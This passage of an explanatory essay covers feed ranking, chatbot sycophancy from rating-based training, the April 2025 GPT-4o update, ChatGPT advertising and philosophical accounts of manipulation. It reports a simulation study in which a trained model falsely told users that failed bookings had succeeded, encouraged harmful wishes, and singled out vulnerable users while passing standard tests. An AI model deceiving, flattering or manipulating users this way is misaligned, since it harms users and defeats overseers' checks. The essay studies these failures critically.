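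Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have a larger effect than in their experiment if a platform adopted them for everybody. Their browser extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media on phones. People who become less hostile tend to share material that is less hostile, which affects their friends. If the ranking favoured constructive posts, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more of them.

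Effects that spread through friends can be much larger than direct effects. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder produced 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends. If the effect of the reranking experiment multiplied in the same way, it would grow from 1.5 points to 8.5. The multiplier need not be the same for feelings about a party, but an experiment on separate individuals could miss an effect this large.

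Longer exposure doesn't necessarily lead to larger effects, though. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for months and did not find a bigger shift than the week-long experiment on X did, but the interventions were too different for a fair comparison. People may also get used to a new feed or stop using it.

Researchers have measured slow, collective effects of older media by comparing whole communities. American cable companies added Fox News in some towns before others, which allowed Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan to estimate that its arrival raised the Republican share of the vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Such a comparison includes the effects of neighbours talking to one another. Luca Braghieri and colleagues similarly used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard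 deviations. But Facebook did not yet have a learned feed like today's, so this is evidence about social media rather than about ranking.

Platforms can best run such comparisons on feeds, because they can change the ranking for a whole region and observe everyone in it. Outsiders mostly rely on volunteers, surveys and browser extensions. Joint projects give them better access, but on the company's terms. Meta paid the costs of the 2020 studies, although it did not pay the academics and could not block publication. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's standard algorithm around the election to reduce untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that differed from the usual one.

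The best way to settle the disagreement would be an experiment that changed the ranking in some regions but not others and followed both groups for a year or more. If the effects on opinions were as small as those in individual feeds, or no larger than the effect of a new television channel, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Effects several times larger would support those who think short experiments miss most of the influence.

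Researchers could run a similar test of whether personalisation matters by letting one system learn from the same people for months and comparing it with another that uses the same arguments on everybody. If personalisation added only the one point or less that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the system's persuasive power would come mostly from its unlimited supply of good arguments. If its advantage kept growing as it learned about each person, it would be persuading people in a way that newspaper and television campaigns cannot.

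## Conversation with a person and with a system trained on approval

Chatbots can be persuasive, but people have always had to listen to advisers with their own motives, and ordinary conversation gives listeners several ways to protect themselves.

### What protects people in ordinary conversation

Suppose Ines is thinking of leaving her job to sell pottery and asks Tom for his opinion. "You'd certainly enjoy the mornings," he says. Ines takes this as a warning, although Tom has said nothing against the plan.

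The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People normally assume that whoever they are talking to is cooperating. A cooperative speaker says enough but not too much, says only what he believes and has evidence for, keeps to the point and is clear. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for a reason a cooperative speaker might have had for making it. Tom has said too little about an important question, so Ines guesses that he would rather not say the rest. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

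A dishonest speaker can take advantage of listeners who assume cooperation. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people could not rely on communication as much as they do unless they could also guard against misinformation. Listeners consider whether a speaker knows the subject and whether he has a reason to mislead them, and they compare what he says with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues call these checks epistemic vigilance. By about the age of four, children already prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

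Because of reputation, Ines doesn't have to catch every exaggeration herself. If Tom praises everything, their friends will notice and tell her. She can also influence him. If she shows him that his doubts about the pottery are mistaken, he may change his mind, and he will probably remember this the next time they talk.

### Knowing why someone chose the evidence

People also learn more from evidence when they know why someone chose it. Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are brown and half are white, and Ines wants to know whether both kinds are safe to eat or only the brown ones. She picks three with her eyes shut, and all three happen to be brown. An expert tells her they are safe. She learns nothing about the white ones, because he would have said the same whether or not they were safe.

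Now suppose the expert picks three safe mushrooms to show her, and all of them are brown. If both kinds were safe and he had picked at random from the safe ones, he would have picked three brown ones only one time in eight. The same three mushrooms are now eight-to-one evidence that only brown ones are safe. If he is trying to teach her, the evidence is even stronger, because he would have made sure to include a white one if white ones were safe. But if he only has brown mushrooms to sell, she has again learned nothing about the white ones.

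Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found in 2011 that young children reason in a similar way. They gave preschoolers a toy with several functions. When an adult taught the children one function, they explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions than when the adult seemed to find that function by accident. The children who were taught apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

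Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) suggest in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* that people may also reason about an algorithm's choices in this way. To do so correctly, Ines would have to know how a chatbot selects the arguments in its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats flattery as a problem of how evidence is sampled. If a chatbot mostly offers Ines points in favour of her pottery plan and she takes them for a fair selection, each answer will make her more confident, whether or not the plan is good.

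### How companies train a chatbot on ratings

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Companies turn it into a chatbot partly by training it on people's judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question, a and b, and choose the one they prefer.
2. The company uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score r.
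3. The chatbot writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual formula for the reward model is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

P is the predicted probability that a person will choose a over b, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P is 50% if the two answers have the same score, 73% if a scores one point more than b, and 88% if a scores two points more. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

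The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why, and this is where flattery can enter. Suppose people choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't 55% of the time. The formula then gives the agreeing answer 0.20 points more. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. With the standard penalty, complete training would change the chatbot's behaviour as follows:

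new odds = old odds × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The odds are the chatbot's probability of giving answer a divided by its probability of giving answer b, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original chatbot agreed half the time and β is 1, it will now agree 55% of the time, which is how often people preferred the agreeing answer. If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and it will agree 88% of the time. A slight preference shared by the people who compare answers can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot, while their random mistakes largely cancel out.

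In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference in three large collections of human comparisons between answers. They define sycophancy as agreement in cases that call for correction or resistance, so a chatbot that correctly tells Ines her sums are right is not sycophantic. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest where the user was right.

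The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When people made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won much more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values in five countries. Flattery therefore depends partly on whose preferences a company collects and how. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a collection in which most agreement is deserved could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

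Companies also use language models as judges in place of people. To test this method, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable qualities that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write marking instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained one small model repeatedly, with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each quality. Emphasising the quality led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it in all 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 3 percentage points (40% against 37%). Emphasising qualities picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

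### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some involving users' feedback and the chatbot's memory of them. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier,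 said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a split test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot, so it was likely to fail to detect the same problem that the new training signal had not captured. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

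By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when split tests look good.

The case shows that thumbs ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product. It doesn't show how much they contributed here, because OpenAI's two accounts give no figures for the separate changes. Both accounts also come from the company that made the mistake.

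### Models trained on simulated users

Before this happened, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested training on users' ratings in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model from Meta, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

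Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings if it mentioned the error, so after training it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. They gave good ratings when it supported a wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and it began to encourage these wishes.

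Few real people would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The trained model encouraged that 2% and gave the other 98% proper advice. It could tell the two groups apart by descriptions of the users' characters, and the result held even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. The model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because the test questions did not resemble conversations with the vulnerable users.

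Safeguards only partly helped. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the data. The trained model stopped inventing bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

The researchers decided what would please the simulated users, so these results don't measure how often training on real ratings would have such effects. But they illustrate why ratings from users carry a risk that ratings from paid strangers mostly don't. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many people share. In a conversation, it has information about the user who will rate it and can exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

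### Measurements from 2026

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared answers from 11 models with answers from people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

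Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves 25% higher on whether they were in the right, and were 10% less willing to do things like apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

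A related experiment tested whether people are more careful with advice from a machine than from a person. Participants read advice about an imaginary dispute, and the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery changed their judgement by about the same amount in both groups. They may not have recognised the flattery, since they rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026).

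These experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved. They don't show whether Ines would be better off talking to neither, or to a friend who also takes her side.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without a chatbot, while others decided after chatting with either an ordinary model or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

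The ordinary model was sycophantic too, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, although 82% of 249 surveyed researchers expected them to move further apart. They also became somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

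Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to flatter them and allow for it, which is a form of epistemic vigilance. Suppose Ines thinks her pottery plan has a 50% chance of success. If a frank friend would praise 90% of plans that will succeed and 10% of those that will fail, his praise should raise her estimate to 90%. If a chatbot would praise 90% of plans that will succeed and 60% of those that will fail, its praise should raise her estimate only to 60%. She will misjudge her chances if she treats the chatbot's praise like the friend's, or if she doesn't notice that an update has changed how often it praises bad plans. People who used AI at least weekly showed more convergence than others, which is consistent with experience helping people allow for flattery.

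The two studies are compatible, because a quarrel involves a person's pride in a way that forecasting the stock market doesn't, and because an approving chatbot could be worse than a disapproving one but still better than none. Their findings on what users want differ, however. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some flattery without wanting more, so companies do not necessarily gain by increasing it.

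Information about the user makes flattery more likely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were fictional, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile rather than how often real users encounter the problem.

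### Courtiers and salespeople

Rulers have long attracted people who learn to please them. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, compared the flatterer to a cuttlefish, which changes colour to match its surroundings. He suggested pretending to change one's mind to see whether the flatterer's opinion changes too. Machiavelli advised princes to choose a few wise advisers and allow only them to speak frankly. A salesperson on commission also learns which compliments lead to a sale. Learning from people's approval how to please them therefore fails the property test.

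A courtier, though, learns mostly from one king, while a chatbot trained on ratings learns from the pooled approval of many people and talks to everyone. A king who wanted frank advice could reward it until his courtiers believed he meant it. Ines can press thumbs-down after every compliment, but she will hardly affect a model that learns from millions of ratings. She can still ask the chatbot to be critical, which may help in her own conversations.

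Politicians and call centres also pool many people's reactions, politicians by testing phrases on focus groups and call centres by basing staff scripts on thousands of earlier calls. These phrases and scripts can't adapt to a listener as freely as a chatbot that has learned from many people's ratings and can discuss Ines's savings and the price of a kiln. A mistake in the chatbot's training can also reach all its users at once. In its statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all.

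The chatbot also has no stake in how its advice turns out. If Ines leaves her job and the pottery doesn't sell, Tom will hear about it and may have to lend her money. A courtier whose advice lost a war might be dismissed or executed. The company behind the chatbot has a stake, but mainly in whether its customers as a whole keep using and paying for the product. Having no stake isn't always a disadvantage for Ines. People distrust salespeople because they have a stake, and Tom might argue against the plan because he would miss having lunch with her.

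Tom and Ines also share a life. He has seen her abandon two earlier hobbies, and if she quarrels with her sister, he can ask the sister what happened. The chatbot usually has only Ines's account. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot with a memory has more information about Ines, but much of it comes from her. Tom's knowledge of her can make him a better critic, but the profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study made the models agree more.

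### Testing and correcting a chatbot

Plutarch's test is awkward to use on a person, who may see through it or remember what the ruler said last week. It works much better on a chatbot. Ines can start a new conversation with the memory switched off, describe the pottery plan as a colleague's idea that she has doubts about, and compare the answers. If the chatbot calls the plan brilliant when she presents it as her own and reckless when she presents it as a colleague's, she knows not to rely on its opinion.

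Researchers can test chatbots for sycophancy on a scale that would be impossible with courtiers. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that sycophancy had not tended to increase over time. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without a user profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so a chatbot can be far less sycophantic than the worst ones, at least on this test. A sycophantic chatbot can also be corrected quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone, whereas a king with a hundred flatterers would have had to replace or reform them one by one.

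However, tests detect only the problems they are designed to detect. OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, and standard tests missed the model that treated 2% of simulated users differently. A result also applies only to the version tested, which the company can replace. Few people will test a chatbot before asking it about a quarrel, while most people check a friend's sincerity without effort.

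### Learning from one user or from all of them

Chatbots learn from users' ratings, which are rarer and more deliberate than the clicks that feeds learn from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feeds optimise for each person separately, whereas chatbots optimise mostly for all their users together. A feed might therefore make people's views diverge, while a chatbot might make them more alike. A chatbot that remembers each user learns from that person separately as well as from all users together.

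Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot and its users can lock each other into a false belief. The model learns beliefs from people, repeats them back, and then learns them again. Users take its answer for an independent opinion, although it partly repeats what they said, so they count the same evidence twice.

In their mathematical model, each user also makes observations of her own, which would eventually lead her to the truth. Lock-in occurs if

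(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

N is the number of users plus one for the chatbot. λ₁ is the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own. Each time recycled confidence goes from the users to the chatbot and back, it is multiplied by the quantity on the left. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, this factor is 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, it is 1.21, and recycled confidence grows nearly sevenfold in ten cycles. Early errors then outweigh all the new observations. If the factor is below 1, the new observations outweigh the early errors.

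A real chatbot has many millions of users, which would make the condition easy to meet if trust didn't depend on group size. But Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, because a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot averaged its users' beliefs instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1). The factor would then equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people and information that the chatbot gets from other sources.

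Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents run on a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, and nearly all held similar views after 200 rounds. In real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found that the variety of ideas in users' messages sometimes dropped suddenly after a new version was released and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. This evidence for the hypothesis is weak, because a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks, and less varied messages are not necessarily more mistaken.

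Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more alike after talking to a chatbot, but in tasks with a correct answer they became more accurate as well. False beliefs have also become entrenched without computers, such as Qiu and colleagues' own example, the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

### Advertising in chatbots

Microsoft showed advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023, but they became common in ChatGPT only in 2026. OpenAI began showing them that February to people who use the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes them as a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. Annualized revenue from the advertisements reached $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21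 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries.

OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets what the user is looking for across several messages, and the system then runs auctions among advertisers. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In October the company announced more tools for measuring whether advertisements work (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

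According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that chooses ChatGPT's advertisements runs separately from the one that writes its answers. If Ines asks whether she can afford to leave her job and sees a sponsored link to a lender, she can see from the label why the link is there and discount it. She would lose this protection if lenders could pay to influence the answer. Newspapers have long tried to keep their reporters and advertising departments apart for a similar reason. OpenAI has promised that lenders can't influence ChatGPT's answers, but Battelle points out that the company has also reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to deal with users.

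Advertising could still affect the answers indirectly. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to keep people chatting. Whether this encourages flattery depends on how much flattery users like, and the experiments on this have produced conflicting results. Outsiders could look for such an effect by regularly asking the free version and an ad-free subscription the same questions. They would have to make sure that both used the same underlying model, and would still miss any change that OpenAI made to both versions.

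## Intention and responsibility: who is doing the influencing

Suppose that late at night, when Ines is tired and least likely to put her phone down, her feed fills with quarrels between strangers. Nobody at the company chose the quarrels or knows that she is tired. The staff chose a measure for the system to increase, and the system found posts that increased it. If a person had worked out when she was weakest and sent her the same posts to keep her awake, most people would say that person was manipulating her. With the feed, it is harder to say who is manipulating her, or whether anyone is.

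Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a more serious imaginary case. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, alongside gun advertisements. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

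### Manipulation with and without intention

Many philosophers think manipulation requires intention. Marcia Baron compares manipulation to a crime, which normally has a mental component as well as an act. On her account, a manipulator means to get someone to do something and shows too little concern for that person's ability to decide. Kate Manne adds that the intention needn't be conscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously want them to feel guilty, but the presents have that effect, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them.

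An example in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) shows why one might think manipulation requires an intention. Alice spends an evening looking at photographs of friends at parties and feels that she is missing out. Her friend Brandon happens to message her then and invite her to a concert. She may accept for poor reasons, but he hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know her mood. Now suppose that she instead sees an advertisement for concert tickets, because an algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. This seems closer to manipulation, although no person knew her mood in this case either.

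*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what is going on. By this definition, a psychiatrist who advertises on a health website isn't manipulating its visitors, but he would be if he showed the advertisement to people whose data suggested depression, at the times of day when they probably felt worst.

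Susser and colleagues think manipulation takes away some of people's control over why they act, and that this harms them even when the manipulation also does them good, as when someone secretly steers a friend into eating better. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the harm.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson leave intention out of their account of manipulation in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They build on definitions that describe the influence rather than the influencer's state of mind. Anne Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of what they should be, usually against that person's interests. Pepp and colleagues use an example to show that this definition is too broad by itself. Jane, who is superstitious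 about stepping on cracks in the pavement, is frightened by a streak of mud that looks like one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

They therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The quarrels in Ines's feed meet this condition, since they are there because people like her tend to keep watching them. The mud that frightens Jane doesn't, since its effect on people like her isn't why it is on the pavement. The condition doesn't require intention, so it can apply to a person, an institution or a machine.

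Pepp and colleagues accept that calling machines manipulative may be loose talk, like saying that a washing machine has decided to play pranks. But they argue that, whatever the word means now, a concept of manipulation that ignores states of mind would be more useful. Regulators could then examine how a system influences people and why it keeps doing so, without having to prove what an engineer was thinking.

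### A feed, a casino and a flatterer

The accounts agree about a man who flatters Ines because he wants to borrow money, as long as she doesn't see through him, but they disagree about the feed.

| Case | Baron | Susser and colleagues | Pepp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man flatters Ines to get a loan | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she doesn't notice | Manipulation |
| A casino owner removes the clocks so that people lose track of time | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the gamblers don't notice | Manipulation |
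| A feed learns to show Ines quarrels | Doubtful, since nobody chose them | Hidden, but doubtful for the same reason | Manipulation, if the quarrels are there because they get past her judgement |

The casino example comes from Benn and Lazar, who deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Many weaknesses affect people even when they know about them, and a gambler who knows the casino has no clocks can still lose track of time. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. This reply works well for a biased adviser but less well for a missing clock, so Benn and Lazar have the better argument here.

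The casino would be much more like the feed if its owner had inherited a building without clocks and never thought about it, while casinos with clocks earned less and closed. Nobody would intend to make the gamblers lose track of time, but the clocks would still be missing because their absence keeps people playing. If manipulation requires intention, this casino isn't manipulating anyone, although it affects the gamblers just as the first one did. Similarly, the flatterer might praise everybody sincerely, having picked up the habit over the years because people he praised invited him back.

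The casino and the flatterer show that an influence can come to exploit people's weaknesses without a computer and without anyone intending it, so this property is not new. These examples also make the intention-free account more attractive, because it treats similar cases the same way.

Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex learned system produced a particular output, so the condition that Pepp and colleagues add may be impossible to check. At a general level, though, the explanation is easy, since the system shows quarrels because it predicts that they will raise the measure it targets. It is harder to tell whether the quarrels hold Ines's attention by bypassing her judgement or because she enjoys them, since her viewing time may be the same either way. The intention-free account thus avoids the difficult question of what the manipulator intends, but it must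 establish how the influence works on the person's mind, which is also difficult. Experiments can help with this, for instance if researchers ask people the next day whether they were glad they watched.

### Markets, customs and rumours

The philosopher Allen Wood thinks that markets and the institution of advertising can manipulate people without any manipulator, by encouraging them to focus on their own immediate wants. Pepp and colleagues find this plausible only if the features of markets and advertising that have this effect exist partly because they have it. Jingles may qualify, since they became common because tunes that stick in people's heads sell things. A rise in the price of coffee after a frost doesn't qualify, because the price rose due to scarcity, not because a higher price impairs anyone's judgement.

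Customs that nobody designed can also put pressure on people. In many places, families spend more on weddings than they can afford because other families do, and a cheap wedding would embarrass them. No family can end the custom alone.

Rumours are closer to feeds. In May 1969, a rumour spread through the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were drugging women in fitting rooms and selling them into prostitution, although no women were missing. People who pass on a rumour tend to drop the dull details and keep the alarming ones, so the version that survives is one that people find hard not to repeat. This process selects for engagement, although no company runs it and no one sets a target for it. Under Pepp and colleagues' condition, such a rumour could count as manipulative even if everyone who repeated it was sincere.

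The main difference is that a company controls the feed. No one could have switched off the rumour in Orléans, although newspapers and local groups campaigned against it. Even if nobody is the author of the quarrels in Ines's feed, the platform's staff could remove them.

### Whether choosing the target makes a company the author

Graff considers whether the missing intention might lie with the company, its employees or the algorithm, and finds problems with each. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of them. Individual employees may not have foreseen the result, even if the company as a whole could have. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is also highly controversial.

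However, a company does intend to increase the measure it targets, and people have often held organisations responsible for what their targets led to. The American bank Wells Fargo set sales targets that many branch employees found they could meet only by cheating, and over several years they opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The executives didn't choose the customers or forge the signatures, but the bank agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. The branch employees shared the blame because they knew they were cheating. A feed has nobody in their position, so if the people who set and maintain its target aren't responsible for the results, no one is.

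They can be responsible for influence they didn't choose, just as a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is responsible for a crash he didn't choose. Graff proposes treating harmful online influence the same way, as a form of negligence. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Autonomy here means being able to act for reasons that are good and that fit one's wider commitments and plans.

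If this is right, a company's responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen, which changes over time. The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment could hardly have predicted that telling people to go to bed would keep them up, but once it had the results, it could foresee that the next campaign might do the same. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that prompted comments and shares. According to documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, the company's own researchers warned that this rewarded outrage, which made keeping the new ranking a deliberate choice.

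The proposal needs a threshold, because supermarkets also predictably weaken people's resolve by putting chocolate beside the till. Graff draws no sharp line between harmful and harmless influence and doubts that one exists. Cardiff University similarly says companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems, but someone still has to decide which precautions are appropriate.

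### Benn and Lazar on unaccountable power

Benn and Lazar think that looking for someone who has wronged Ines misses most of the problem. They are more concerned with whether a few companies have any right to the power that stochastic manipulation gives them over whole populations.

These companies' only claim to that power is that their users agreed to it, but Ines can consent only for herself. If she withholds a fact about herself, a company may still be able to infer it from her other habits and from what similar people have revealed. If she leaves a platform, the platform still affects the elections she votes in. She also has no bargaining power, because her data is almost worthless without everybody else's. Benn and Lazar compare the users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle. A collector buys a full set without telling them what the pieces are worth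 together. Each sale may be fair, especially since assembling the puzzle takes skill and money. But Benn and Lazar think the community as a whole should decide who gets the wealth, knowledge and power that people's data creates when combined, and it has never done so.

One of their examples is the COVID-19 pandemic. Technology companies held data about people's movements and contacts that could have helped show how the disease spread, but democratic governments could use it only on the companies' terms. Executives at Apple and Google therefore decided how to balance privacy against public health. Even someone who thinks the executives decided well may doubt that they should have been the ones to decide.

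A defender of the platforms can reply that nobody elects newspaper owners or film studios either, although they influence millions of people. We put up with this because audiences can go elsewhere, rivals compete and the law applies to everyone. Platforms have rivals too, and most experiments have found smaller effects on opinions than Benn and Lazar's remark about changing "the destiny of nations" suggests. The defender can also argue that requiring public approval for a feed's ranking would in practice give a government a say in what people read, which may be more dangerous than leaving the ranking to companies that answer to nobody. Benn and Lazar partly agree, because they think giving governments the same access would be even worse than leaving it with the companies. They describe the situation as an impasse.

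This reply is a good reason not to let politicians set the weights. It is much weaker against measures that limit a company's power without passing it to the state, such as letting independent researchers run experiments on the feed or letting users choose a ranking made by someone else.

The argument about consent also applies to newspapers, because someone who cancels a subscription still lives under the government that other readers elect. But outsiders can check a newspaper more easily than millions of personalised feeds, so secrecy is a stronger objection to platforms than lack of consent.

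### *Moody v. NetChoice* and *Anderson v. TikTok*

American courts have had to decide whose speech a feed is, because the answer affects two legal protections. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's own speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post.

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. When the laws reached the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for further analysis and left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expressive. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about an algorithm that just shows each user "whatever the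 algorithm thinks the user will like". Such a feed might not express any person's judgement. The Florida case is still going on, and Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that a judge had refused to decide it for either side without a trial.

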